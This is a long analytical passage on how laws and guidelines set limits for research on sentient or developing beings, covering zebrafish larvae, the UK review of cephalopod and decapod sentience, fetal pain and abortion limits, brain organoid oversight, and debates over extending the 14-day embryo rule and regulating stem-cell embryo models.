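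For fish, the written limit is the stage at which they begin feeding independently. Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes*, from a Norwegian body that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, notes that neither EU nor Norwegian rules define "independently feeding" any further. Labs that keep zebrafish commonly take it to mean 120 hours after fertilisation. A zebrafish hatches on about the third day and lives on its yolk until about the fifth, when it starts to hunt. The 120-hour figure does not fit trout, which live on their yolk for weeks.

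Feeding shows that a larva can manage on its own, but it is weak evidence about whether the larva can feel pain. On its second day, a zebrafish swims away from a touch, though a simple reflex could explain that. Five-day-old larvae swim less in water that contains a little acid, and in 2017 Javier Lopez-Luna and colleagues found that painkillers prevented this. That is better evidence of something like pain, but nobody has shown that something like pain begins at 120 hours rather than at 100.

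The limit has not changed, and researchers have adapted to it. In 2013, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted a standard toxicity test that exposes fish embryos to chemicals for 96 hours, ending a day before they become protected animals. The test spares many older fish, but it could harm the embryos, depending on what a four-day-old fish can feel.

### Octopuses, crabs and the 2022 Act

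In 2005 a scientific panel advised the EU to protect cephalopods and decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps, but the directive left decapods out. In 2021 the British Parliament was considering a bill to make ministers take account of animal sentience. The bill initially covered only vertebrates, and the government asked a team led by Jonathan Birch to assess both groups of invertebrates.

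The team published its findings as LSE's *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), which drew on more than 300 studies. It used eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to damage.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to injury.
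5. It weighs the threat of injury against the chance of a reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
7. It learns to associate harmful events with other things, beyond merely getting used to them.
8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when it is injured.

Hermit crabs illustrate the fifth criterion. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs were less likely to leave shells of a type they preferred. A simple reflex would have driven them out of either type equally. For the eighth criterion, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acid and then numbed the wound in a particular chamber. The octopuses later preferred that chamber, but uninjured octopuses given the same anaesthetic did not.

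Birch's team graded its confidence that each group met each criterion, from very low to very high. It called the evidence of sentience "very strong" if a group met at least seven criteria with high or very high confidence, and "strong" if it met five or six. Octopuses met seven and true crabs met five. Nautiloids, which are cephalopods with coiled shells, scored lowest and met only one, according to the news site Refractor.

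A low score may mean that an animal lacks the relevant features, or only that nobody has looked for them. Few researchers, for example, have run pain experiments on nautiloids. The team therefore recommended that the law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. This makes the law easier to apply, because nobody has to identify which family a shrimp belongs to, but it also extends findings about a few well-studied animals to roughly 15,000 species of decapod, most of them untested.

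LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that the government extended the bill on 19 November 2021. The animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, was less cautious about the evidence than the review, saying "the science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". Taken literally, his statement includes barnacles and mussels.

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod, but it doesn't define sentience. A minister can add other invertebrates by regulation. People can therefore work out whether the Act covers a particular creature from its zoological classification and any such regulations, without assessing the evidence that it is sentient.

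The Act created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animal welfare when making policy, and ministers have to respond. It sets no rules for how people treat animals such as lobsters. It also did not change the law on experiments, which still covered only vertebrates and cephalopods when the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* appeared in May 2026. A British lab therefore needs a licence to operate on a squid but not on a crab, although Parliament has recognised both as sentient.

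### When a fetus might feel pain

Doctors who operate on fetuses need to know whether a fetus can feel pain, and the question has also become part of the politics of abortion. Hardly anyone now doubts that newborns can feel pain, so the dispute is mainly about when that capacity begins. Doctors count the weeks of gestation from the start of the woman's last period, about two weeks before fertilisation.

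The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists' *Fetal Awareness* (2010) concluded that before 24 weeks a fetus "cannot experience pain in any sense". It based this on the view of most neuroscientists that pain requires the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and on the fact that the nerve pathways from the body to the cortex are not intact before then.

In December 2022 the Royal College published an updated review, which concluded that pain was unlikely before 28 weeks. The neuroscientist Maria Fitzgerald set out the evidence in a talk at a medical conference (Fitzgerald (2024), in *RCOG update on fetal awareness*). Much of it comes from premature babies during blood tests, when researchers compare their reactions to a heel prick and to a light touch. Before about 33 weeks, the babies' movements and facial expressions are the same for both. One study found that in babies younger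 than 28 weeks, a nappy change had a greater effect than the heel prick. Fitzgerald concludes that babies start to distinguish pain from touch at about 33 weeks, and that pain before then is unlikely.

This is good evidence that early reactions to injury are not specific to injury, but weaker evidence that they involve no pain. A baby who pulls the same face at a touch and a cut may feel pain from both or from neither, or may feel a difference that its face cannot yet show. The review's wording partly reflects this uncertainty. It sets a later gestational date than the 2010 review did, but describes pain before that date as "unlikely", where the earlier review said "cannot".

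Two years before the update, Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann argued in *Reconsidering Fetal Pain* (2020) that fetuses might feel pain much earlier in pregnancy. Derbyshire, a pain researcher who supports abortion rights, had previously argued that fetuses cannot feel pain. Bockmann opposes abortion. They pointed to patients who still report pain despite extensive damage to parts of the cortex that many scientists thought essential for it. They also pointed to nerves from the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, which from about 12 weeks reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex. They thought this might be enough for a raw pain that the fetus feels but cannot reflect on. They did not claim to have proved this, but they thought it reckless to act as if the matter were settled.

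Fitzgerald accepts roughly the same timing for the nerves' arrival at the subplate but gives a different account of their function. She describes these early connections as "instructional rather than sensory", because they generate the spontaneous activity that a healthy cortex needs to develop.

In 2010 Nebraska banned most abortions from 20 weeks after fertilisation on the stated ground that a fetus can feel pain by then, although scientists disagreed about this. More than a dozen states passed similar laws. As a precaution, Utah in 2016 required doctors to give the fetus pain relief during most abortions from 20 weeks, but doctors objected that there was no standard way to do it.

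| Who proposed the date | Weeks of gestation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Derbyshire and Bockmann, 2020 | 12 | Nerves from the thalamus reach the subplate |
| Nebraska, 2010 | 22 (20 after fertilisation) | Legislators found that a fetus can feel pain by then |
| Royal College, 2010 | 24 | Nerve pathways reach the cortex |
| Royal College, 2022 | 28 | Pain is unlikely before then |
| Fitzgerald, 2024 | about 33 | Babies react differently to a blade and a touch |

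The earliest and latest dates are 21 weeks apart, which is more than half of a normal pregnancy. The two-thirds rule for animals would fall at about 27 weeks in humans. Any of these dates would be fairly easy to enforce, because ultrasound can estimate a fetus's age to within a week or two. But a legislator can find an expert to support almost any date in the middle of pregnancy.

Nebraska's later votes on abortion suggest that its legislators cared about more than fetal pain. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which had made bans earlier in pregnancy very hard to defend in court. In 2023 a Nebraska bill to ban most abortions from about six weeks failed by one vote, and legislators then passed a 12-week limit. Nobody in the table thinks an embryo can feel pain at six weeks. Many supporters of the 20-week law probably saw it as the strictest limit the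 courts might allow.

Britain's 24-week limit for most abortions is based on viability, the point at which a fetus has a fair chance of surviving outside the womb. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists could therefore revise its estimate of when a fetus can first feel pain without undermining the legal limit.

### Organoids and the missing number

Organoids are harder to assess than fetuses because they cannot grimace or pull a limb away. Most are about the size of a lentil. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) estimates that today's organoids have up to one or two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. Labs also join organoids into larger structures called assembloids, and one four-part assembloid reproduces the pathway that carries pain and touch signals towards the brain.

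The experts at the conference still thought it unlikely that current organoids feel anything. Organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many scientists think mammals need for consciousness. They also have no sense organs and no body to regulate, unless a lab transplants them into an animal.

In 2018 Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini proposed identifying organoids that might be conscious by adapting the perturbational complexity index, the pulse test that Massimini had helped develop for brain-injured patients. But an organoid can't report whether it was conscious, so there is no way to check whether the human cut-off applies to it.

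In 2019 Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed treating brain organoids as potentially conscious once they are as developed as the brain of a fetus at about 20 weeks. Researchers could still use them, but under rules like those for laboratory animals. They would have to show that nothing simpler would do, use as few organoids as possible and cause no more suffering than the study required. Less developed organoids would need only the ordinary checks on stem cell research.

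A 20-week limit is hard to apply to organoids because they do not mature on a fetus's schedule. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that most organoids resemble the brain tissue of a fetus a few months after conception, that some older ones have acquired features of a newborn's brain, and that the oldest on record have lived for five years. A five-year-old organoid is far past 20 weeks, but it may have no thalamus, and its centre may be dead because nutrients cannot reach it. An inspector would need an expert to say whether age or anatomy mattered, even though a fixed limit was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

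In April 2021 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged it extremely unlikely that organoids would be able to feel pain in the foreseeable future. They found existing oversight adequate for the time being and recommended revisiting the question as organoids became more complex.

China has come closest to writing a limit. In April 2025 a national ethics committee issued what seem to be the first official guidelines specifically on organoids. *Ethical Guideline for Organoid Research* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports that labs must monitor the electrical activity and complexity of brain organoids to identify "potential ethical thresholds". But *Charting bioethical frontiers* (Zhou, Lei and Han, 2025) points out that the guidelines give no numbers.

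Zhou and colleagues propose a stricter review for any organoid that produces powerful, synchronised electrical waves at 60 to 100 cycles per second for more than, for example, three seconds. An inspector could check this from a recording. However, waves at similar frequencies can also occur in anaesthetised brains, so they are a doubtful sign of feeling. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that organoid signals are noisy and prone to false positives, and would look for supporting evidence, such as mature cells and complex synapses, before applying the strictest measures.

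In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met for a conference at Asilomar, in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Some participants suggested "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would make an ethical review compulsory. The conference report does not give values for any of these triggers.

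In *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* (2023), the philosopher Alex McKeown doubts that researchers should look for the threshold at which organoids become conscious. The direct way to find it, he explains, is to make conscious organoids, which could cause the suffering that the threshold is meant to prevent. Some research may also require suffering, for instance if a treatment for a stress disorder has to work on tissue under stress. McKeown would let research continue without a rule to stop at consciousness, because he thinks the likely benefits to patients outweigh the risk. He is right that the search could cause suffering, but a regulator could avoid the search by setting a limit well below any plausible threshold.

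Britain has no regulator that could enforce a limit on organoids. The Human Tissue Authority has no power over them, because the law excludes material that labs create outside the body, and the embryo regulator's powers end once a lab takes an embryo apart to make stem cells. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research on patients, confirmed that it covers such work only "if it involves people or their tissue" (HRA (2026)). Researchers do not always have to tell their own universities what they are growing. One Swiss company rents out remote access to living neural cultures for about $1,000 a month and does not require customers to disclose what they use them for.

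The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thought a new law would be premature because current organoids are too simple. It recommended that experts agree on a set of indicators of possible sentience that would trigger closer scrutiny of a project but not automatically stop it. It also asked research institutions to keep a record of all organoid work. In July, the British Neuroscience Association described a meeting at which interested organisations agreed to write guidance together (BNA, 2026). On 29 October, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026) announced the alliance, whose members include regulators, scientific societies and a tissue bank. One of its tasks is to develop a shared understanding of what "sentience" means for an organoid.

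As of December 2026, no government, funder or scientific society appears to have adopted a sentience cut-off for organoids. *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, a recent literature survey, lists the lack of defined "consciousness" thresholds as a gap in current guidelines.

### From a test of feeling to a list

The drafting of the EU directive shows how a test based on evidence of suffering can become a list of animal groups. The European Parliament (2009) endorsed a preamble that referred to covering unborn vertebrates "in cases where there is scientific evidence" of an increased risk of suffering, and specific invertebrates on a similar condition. A year later, the final version named mammals and cephalopods instead. A lab that used chick embryos could have argued with an inspector about whether the evidence was good enough under the earlier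 wording, but the final wording excludes those embryos because chicks are not mammals.

The other cases fit this pattern. The evidence for sentience in invertebrates varies in strength, but the 2022 Act lists two groups of them. American legislators used a disputed theory of fetal pain to set abortion limits at a fixed number of weeks. Organoid policy has no agreed age, stage or list, and no enforceable sentience limit. In these few cases, no official decides whether a new kind of being can feel and then enforces that decision project by project.

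Officials enforce judgements about how much an animal suffers. Under the directive, labs classify each procedure by its expected severity and later report its actual severity. The directive also generally forbids causing severe pain that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. A vet can apply this standard to a mouse because an injured mouse hunches, stops grooming and eats less. The standard also depends on the law having already settled that mice can feel pain. Otherwise, a lab accused of causing severe pain could argue that the mouse felt none.

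Sentience criteria therefore seem enforceable as an entry test only after someone turns them into an age, a stage or a list. Case-by-case judgement can then work for the beings that qualify.

New evidence does not reliably change a limit once it has been written down. The directive calls for regular review "in light of evolving science", but Britain changed the fetal limit in its animal law to match Europe's, and Nebraska changed its limit when the courts allowed it. The clearest case of evidence changing the law is that of crabs and lobsters, where the government had itself commissioned the review while a suitable bill was already before Parliament.

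## What happened when embryo culture reached the fourteen-day limit

For about three decades, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the lab long enough to reach the 14-day limit on embryo research. When Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, labs could keep embryos alive for only five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). An embryo normally attaches to the lining of the womb about a week after fertilisation, and labs had no good substitute for the womb.

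Two teams got past that obstacle in 2016, one led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at the University of Cambridge and the other by Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York. Both let embryos donated by IVF patients attach to the bottom of a dish. Without any maternal cells, the embryos still organised themselves much as they would in the womb. Their cells separated into those that would form the fetus and those that would form the placenta and yolk sac, and the first fluid-filled cavities opened. The work also revealed a new type of yolk-sac tissue. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* that nobody could have predicted this tissue from studying mice.

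Accounts of how long the embryos lived differ slightly. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says both teams reached 14 days, while Greely's *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* refers to several groups that reached 12 or 13. According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, the researchers chose to stop by day 14, or when the primitive streak formed, to respect an international norm and, in the British case, to obey the law. No federal statute in the United States limits how long a lab may grow an embryo, so the New York researchers stopped at a limit set only by guidelines.

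No laboratory appears to have published a culture of a human embryo past day 14 since then, though experiments on monkeys suggest it would be possible. Clark and colleagues cite work that kept monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days, and in 2023 two Chinese teams reached day 25. Human embryos may be harder to grow, but researchers would have to go past the limit to find out.

### How the stem cell society dropped its ban

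The International Society for Stem Cell Research is a professional body whose guidelines have no legal force, though many funders, journals and universities expect scientists to follow them. The 2016 version sorted research into three categories. Work in Category 1 was exempt from specialised review, work in Category 2 needed it, and the society prohibited anything in Category 3. Growing an embryo past day 14, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that came first, was in Category 3.

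In 2021 the society removed it from that category. Clark and colleagues describe how a working group, which included Brivanlou, reached this decision after 14 months of discussion. The group did not simply move longer culture into Category 2, where the standard example still ends at day 14. It set out conditions under which a country could begin to review such projects:

- Scientific academies, funders and regulators should lead a public conversation about the science and the ethics.
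- That conversation should produce broad public support in the country concerned.
- Local law and policy must allow the research.
- A specialised committee must agree that the aim of each project justifies the extra days.
- The project must use as few embryos as possible.

The group thought that a blanket prohibition could hold back important research, and it did not want to wait for the next revision of the society's guidelines, which happens only every five years or so. But it also warned against assuming that the public would support an extension. Some members argued for keeping the limit for now, because labs had only just gained access to the second week of development and scientists had yet to show the public what they had learned from the first.

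The society did not replace the 14-day limit with a new one, probably in part because of how the group reached agreement. Most members wanted to extend the limit and some did not, but all of them could accept leaving the question to each country. A proposal of 21 or 28 days would have forced the opponents to vote against it and prejudged the public conversation that the group was asking for.

Greely asked where research would stop if the guidelines set no limit, and whether a lab could then grow an embryo to 20 weeks. Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher, objected that the society had dropped the limit before the public debate instead of after it. Robin Lovell-Badge, the developmental biologist who led the revision of the guidelines, replied that scientists still could not do whatever they liked, because every project would have to pass a specialised review.

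Lovell-Badge's reply addresses the fear that labs would rush ahead, but it does not answer Greely. A committee with no fixed end point has to set one for each project, and it may drift the way Williams described, by comparing each request with the last one it approved. Baylis also had a point about bargaining, because once a society withdraws its own prohibition, people who want to keep the limit have one fewer institution on their side.

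The society's decision changed no national law, so it mattered most where no law backed the limit. In Britain, *Regulating embryo models in the UK* explains, growing an embryo past day 14 or the primitive streak is still a criminal offence. Japan's limit is in several sets of government guidelines, and the *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* notes that only some of these rest on a statute. In the United States, Congress bars federal money for research that destroys embryos, but little except professional guidelines stops a privately funded lab in a permissive state from going past day 14.

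### The return to numbers

Most prominent proposals since 2021 have named a specific day as the limit. Scientists often call the period from day 14 to about day 28 the "black box" of human development. They can study embryos in a dish before this period, and can sometimes obtain tissue from miscarriages and terminated pregnancies after it. They have very little material from the period itself, because many women do not yet know they are pregnant at that stage.

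| Who proposed the limit | Year | Days | Main reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greely | 2022 | 35 | Available fetal tissue: very hard to obtain any earlier |
| Health Council of the Netherlands | 2023 | 28 | Scientific use: opens the whole black box |
| HFEA, the UK regulator | By 2025 | 28 | Scientific use |
| Alejandro De Los Angeles and colleagues, in *Nature* | 2025 | 28 | Scientific use: the present limit blocks important research |
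| Nuffield Council on Bioethics | 2026 | 30 | Scientific use, with safeguards that answer public concerns |

The Dutch council could only advise the government, not change the law. *Human embryo research*, an article by the British law firm Bristows, reports that supporters of the council's proposal hoped for progress on congenital disorders, infertility and miscarriage.

Greely is the most explicit about using the supply of tissue to set the limit. In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, he says nobody has found a generally satisfactory answer to how long it is ethical to experiment on a developing embryo, so he asks instead when researchers would really need lab-grown embryos. He answers that they would need them for the first four or five weeks of development, after which they could use tissue from pregnancies that had already ended.

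This gives research a stopping point that does not depend on what an embryo can feel. It also makes the dispute between 28 and 35 days partly factual, since a regulator could count how many tissue samples of each age researchers receive. However, the supply of tissue depends on abortion law, on when women learn that they are pregnant, and on how many agree to donate. If a country restricted abortion and donations fell, the same argument would support a later limit, although nothing about the embryo would have changed. British officials had warned the Warnock committee in 1983 about limits that rest on such practical circumstances.

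Sentience is not the main reason for any of the limits in the table, but it does set a later upper limit. The earliest date seriously defended in the debate on fetal pain is 12 weeks of gestation, about day 70 after fertilisation. Greely's limit, the latest of the five, is half that age. Someone who cared only about pain could therefore accept any of the five without deciding who is right about the fetal brain.

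The same is not true of someone who wants to stop before the nervous system begins to form. The Warnock committee mentioned a neural-tube limit set a few days before day 22 or 23, and all five proposals run past it. Newer evidence gives this cautious position a little more room. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes a British study from 2021 that examined rare material from pregnancies terminated 16 to 19 days after fertilisation and found that neural differentiation had not begun. On this evidence, a limit of 16 or 17 days would still come before the first nerve cells. A limit of 28 days would come after them, so its supporters have to rely on the claim that a nervous system can exist for some time before it can produce pain. That claim is very plausible for a four-week embryo, but it is about function, and the Warnock committee avoided functional limits because nobody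 could date when the functions begin.

### The Nuffield Council's thirty days

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, had held a workshop on the question soon after the 2016 experiments. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* records that the participants saw no particular reason to expect rapid progress from longer culture. Montgomery, the council's former chair, thought Parliament was unlikely to consider a change without a much clearer scientific case.

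On 8 December 2026, after a much longer review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a legal maximum of 30 days. It concluded that research up to that point could reduce suffering, for example by making IVF more successful and miscarriage less common. It also said the extra days would let scientists study the closure of the neural tube and the first stages of organ formation. Neural tube closure, which some people in 1984 saw as a reason to stop, is one of the main reasons to continue in the new proposal, because failures of closure cause conditions such as spina bifida.

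The council's choice of subject probably also explains why it preferred 30 days to 28. The last part of the neural tube usually closes at about day 28. Under a 28-day limit, a lab might have to destroy a slightly slow embryo just before the closure it wanted to observe.

No project would get the full 30 days automatically. A team that wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit, which the HFEA would write into the licence and enforce. Suppose a team wants to watch the heart begin to beat, at around day 22, and persuades the HFEA that it needs until day 24. If the team still has a living embryo on day 25, it has broken its licence, even though the law would allow another lab to continue. An inspector would still need only the licence and the dated records. The HFEA would already have made the difficult judgement about how many days the science requires when it approved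 the application.

All of this is still a recommendation. UK law says 14 days, and changing it would take new legislation.

### What the public said

The council drew on a public dialogue that Ipsos ran with two partner organisations in 2025 and 2026. Sciencewise, a public dialogue programme that helped to commission the work, describes the method in *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025). First, 129 people from 21 groups took part in discussions that community organisations helped to run. Many belonged to groups that researchers seldom consult, or had relevant personal experience. Then about 100 people, chosen to reflect the UK population, met six times in February and March 2026. They heard from specialists in science, law, ethics and faith, and discussed whether to keep the limit, replace it with a new fixed limit, or judge each project separately.

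The organisers did not ask for a vote on these options. Participants disagreed about whether the limit should change, but most wanted some fixed limit in law. They also regarded sentience and the capacity for pain as "a clear red line", and wanted the rules to respond if scientists discovered that either began earlier than expected. Their position seems similar to the Warnock committee's, in which concern about feeling helps explain why there must be a limit, but the limit is set as a number of days.

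Opponents of the recommendation cite different evidence. LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026), which republishes an article by the campaign group Right to Life UK, cites a 2023 HFEA consultation. Of the 4,563 members of the public who answered one question, 4,429 (97%) opposed the proposed change. Opposition was 85% when organisations and other respondents were included. LifeNews also quotes the Nuffield Council's report, according to which many people in the dialogue saw the 14-day rule as "a strong basis for public acceptance of the science".

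The consultation figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Anybody could respond, and campaigners on such subjects often urge their supporters to do so. And the question was whether ministers should be able to amend the Act more easily, through secondary legislation. Secondary legislation gets less scrutiny in Parliament than a new Act, so a person could support a 30-day limit and still answer no.

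The dialogue's participants were better informed and more representative, but they were few, and nobody counted how many wanted an extension. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the embryologist Norah Fogarty defends the size of the main group as normal for this kind of exercise. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics in Oslo, raises a more serious objection in the same collection. She argues that the public heard about the benefits of longer culture from scientists, who have the most to gain from it, and that scientists made similar promises about embryonic stem cells decades ago. The Nuffield Council can reasonably claim public support for a fixed limit with strict oversight, but it has much less evidence of support for extending it to day 30.

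### The case for staying at fourteen

Bruce Blackshaw and Daniel Rodger argued against Sophia McCully's proposal to extend the limit to 28 days in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. McCully had listed many possible benefits, but they replied that these did not address the Warnock committee's reasons for its limit, which they thought still held. They dated the formation of the central nervous system to about day 22, six days before McCully's proposed limit.

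The strength of Blackshaw and Rodger's case depends on which of the committee's reasons a person accepts. The argument from twinning counts equally against culturing embryos to day 16 or to day 30, whatever scientists might learn by continuing. Their case is weaker if the reason is pain, because a nervous system first appears long before any known ability to process pain.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics draws on the same article for two practical objections. The first is that research on the second week of development is still new, so there is plenty to do within the existing limit. That was a good reason to wait in 2021, but it weakens with each year of work on those embryos. The second is that an embryo attached to plastic may not develop as it would in a womb. Clark and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem even before day 14, since the cultures did not consistently keep the yolk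 sac cavity open.

The second objection could become more serious as embryos are cultured for longer. If embryos in a dish gradually depart from normal development, a lab might destroy a 28-day-old embryo and learn mostly about the effects of the dish. Researchers lack embryos of the same age from pregnancies, which they would need for comparison. Monkey studies can partly make up for this, because scientists can compare cultured monkey embryos with ones that grew in the womb. A regulator could require such evidence before approving each further stage.

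### Structures with no day one

While the debate about embryos continued, biologists began to make *embryo models*, which are structures grown from stem cells that resemble embryos. No count from fertilisation can apply to them because they do not come from fertilisation. Some models copy only one process, such as the formation of the segments that become the spine. Others include the tissues that would form the placenta and yolk sac. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team in Israel reported a model that resembled a human embryo of about 14 days.

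Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* that a limit set in days does not work for these models, because the models can skip stages, do not develop at a predictable pace, and may contain some of an embryo's tissues without the rest.

Embryo models can skip stages of development, which defeats both the fourteen-day and the primitive-streak parts of the British limit. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* reports that a model can jump to a stage equivalent to day 17 of normal development without ever forming a primitive streak. If a lab put the cells together on a Monday and had such a model by Friday, a law that counted from the day of assembly would still give the lab nine more days, and an inspector who looked for a streak would not find one. The same law would stop a model of a piece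 of spine on day 14, even if it had no brain or heart and no prospect of developing them.

Clark and colleagues note that most legislation does not treat embryo models as embryos. Australia is an exception. Its law counts some of the more complete models as embryos, according to *Beyond integration* (Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues, 2026). This definition brings those models under the law, but an inspector must still work out what stage a particular model has reached.

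### Limits on the features themselves

John Aach, George Church and two colleagues had already argued in a 2017 *eLife* paper that no adjustment to the 14-day rule would fix this problem. The rule depends on every embryo following the same path. If all embryos must form a primitive streak before they can form a brain, a ban on passing the streak also prevents the brain. But once scientists can build embryo-like structures by other routes, a structure might acquire a morally worrying feature without passing the point where the law would have stopped it. Aach and colleagues therefore proposed basing limits as directly as possible on the worrying features, such as whatever an entity needs to feel pain.

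The argument made by Aach and colleagues is sound as far as it goes. Age can stand in for anatomy only while the two are linked, and stem cell research has broken that link. But a limit based on features is harder to write and apply than one based on age. Somebody has to decide which features matter, and inspectors need a way to detect them or, if possible, predict them. Aach and colleagues did not offer a finished list, and called for a broad inquiry to develop one.

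The stem cell society first tried a simpler proxy. Its 2021 guidelines divided embryo models into *integrated* ones, which include the supporting tissues as well as the embryo itself and might develop further, and *non-integrated* ones, which do not. Labs had to submit work on integrated models for full review and keep the models in culture for the shortest time the research required. They normally had only to report work on non-integrated models. The society exempted both kinds from the 14-day rule and prohibited placing either in a womb.

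The society abandoned this distinction in 2025, after four years. Moris and colleagues explain that a model may develop morally relevant features without supporting tissues, so the exempt group could include some of the most troubling cases. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026) also reports the change. The society's guidelines now require a local committee to oversee all but the simplest models, to a degree "proportionate to the complexity of the model". They also prohibit growing a model towards the point where it might survive as a baby.

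The new wording covers more cases but gives less guidance. Moris and colleagues point out that nobody has specified how to measure complexity, so two committees could treat the same model differently. BioNews' *Complexity without ethics* argues that complexity matters only if it makes morally relevant features more likely. On this argument, a committee that asks about those features is still asking whether the model is integrated, but in different words. The article also objects to giving each committee so much discretion without shared standards.

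Moris and colleagues try to supply such standards. Their framework asks committees to consider five matters together:

| Feature | What the committee would ask |
|---|---|
| Developmental stage | Which period of development will the model copy, and where will the work stop? |
| Integration of organs | Which tissues will form, and will they work together? |
| Fetal potential | Could the model reach a fetal stage, on its own or with support from the lab? |
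| Neural circuits | Could it form working circuits, and how will the team prevent this? |
| Public concern | Will it have a beating heart, limbs or a face? |

They insist that no single feature should act as a cut-off, but they also want researchers to name an end point for the project in each application and say how often they will check for it. The end point need not be a number of days. A team studying the segments of the spine, for example, might agree to stop when cells begin to leave them, and would need a new approval to continue. Once a committee has accepted an end point, it works as a rule for that project, although a different committee might have accepted a later one.

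Under the framework's precautionary approach to pain, researchers should stop well short of creating anything that could be sentient or conscious, unless they have very strong reasons. Moris and colleagues also consider the possibility of growing an advanced model in an anaesthetic, which closely resembles Warnock's example of the anaesthetised embryo. They think this could raise new moral questions, because the lab would have suppressed the model's capacity to feel without removing it.

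A rival proposal keeps sentience as the reason for the limit but uses anatomical features to set it. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models*, by De Los Angeles, Bayne and colleagues, has one fixed principle, that no embryo model should ever become capable of sentience. Ordinary projects would stop when the neural tube closes, or when the model has both limb buds and a set number of *somites*, the blocks of tissue that become the spine and its muscles. An embryo has these features at around day 28. With stricter oversight, a project could continue to the equivalent of day 56.

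An inspector can look for a limb bud and count somites under a microscope, so the first stage of this scheme would be fairly easy to administer. It works less well for partial models, because a structure with a lot of brain tissue but no spine or limbs might never show the signs at which researchers are supposed to stop growing it.

The later stage has a smaller margin than it seems. De Los Angeles and colleagues say that day 56 is well before the earliest debated threshold of sentience, which is true if the threshold is the arrival of nerves beneath the cortex at about day 70. But Moris and colleagues put the first sensitivity to touch at around eight weeks of development, which is day 56. In 1979 the US Ethics Advisory Board considered a threshold based on response to touch. A reflex is poor evidence of feeling, so the margin may well be large enough, but only if we set aside one of the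 oldest proposed definitions of sentience.

BioNews' *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* reports that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has responded to the same concern by asking Parliament for legislation to prevent embryo models from becoming capable of pain or awareness, if that ever becomes possible. The purpose is clear, but an inspector could not apply such a law until someone specified which features to look for.

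### Did the limit hold, and did it ever bind?

In 2017, when embryos in culture were first approaching day 14, Warnock warned that people would see any extension as the start of a slippery slope, and that only a fixed limit could prevent one. Later events partly support her view. Britain's limit has been in force for 36 years, and no British lab is known to have exceeded it. Since the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its own 14-day limit in 2021, several respected bodies have proposed extending the limit by two weeks or more.

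The word "only" is harder to defend. After 2021, no law or international guideline stopped a privately funded American lab at day 14, yet no American lab appears to have published a longer culture. Scientists may have kept following the old limit because it was still a focal point, even after it left the guidelines. They may also have feared a public backlash or found the work too difficult. Five years is a short test, and a slippery slope could still appear. So far, removing the limit from the guidelines has changed what people propose much more than what they do in the lab.

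A fixed limit also doesn't stay fixed by itself. The three members of the Warnock committee who opposed all embryo research predicted in 1984 that people would erode the time limit, and pressure to extend it began almost as soon as labs could reach it. If Parliament extended the limit to 30 days, those dissenters would have been right that it would loosen. That might not amount to a slide, though, because an open vote on one new number differs from a series of small exceptions that nobody notices.

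Whether Parliament can defend a new limit depends largely on the reason it gives for extending the old one. Scientific usefulness alone provides no stopping point, because later stages of development will always be worth studying. A legislature that moved the limit to day 30 only because the research was promising would have no answer ready when scientists asked for day 60. The supply of fetal tissue does provide a stopping point, at least while the supply lasts. Sentience provides a much later one, but its date is disputed.

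In the collection from the Science Media Centre, Smajdor writes that the fourteen-day limit had "little if any effect in restricting scientists' freedom" when the authorities agreed on it, and that scientists called for an extension as soon as longer culture seemed feasible. She wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, or only a symbol of what the public would accept.

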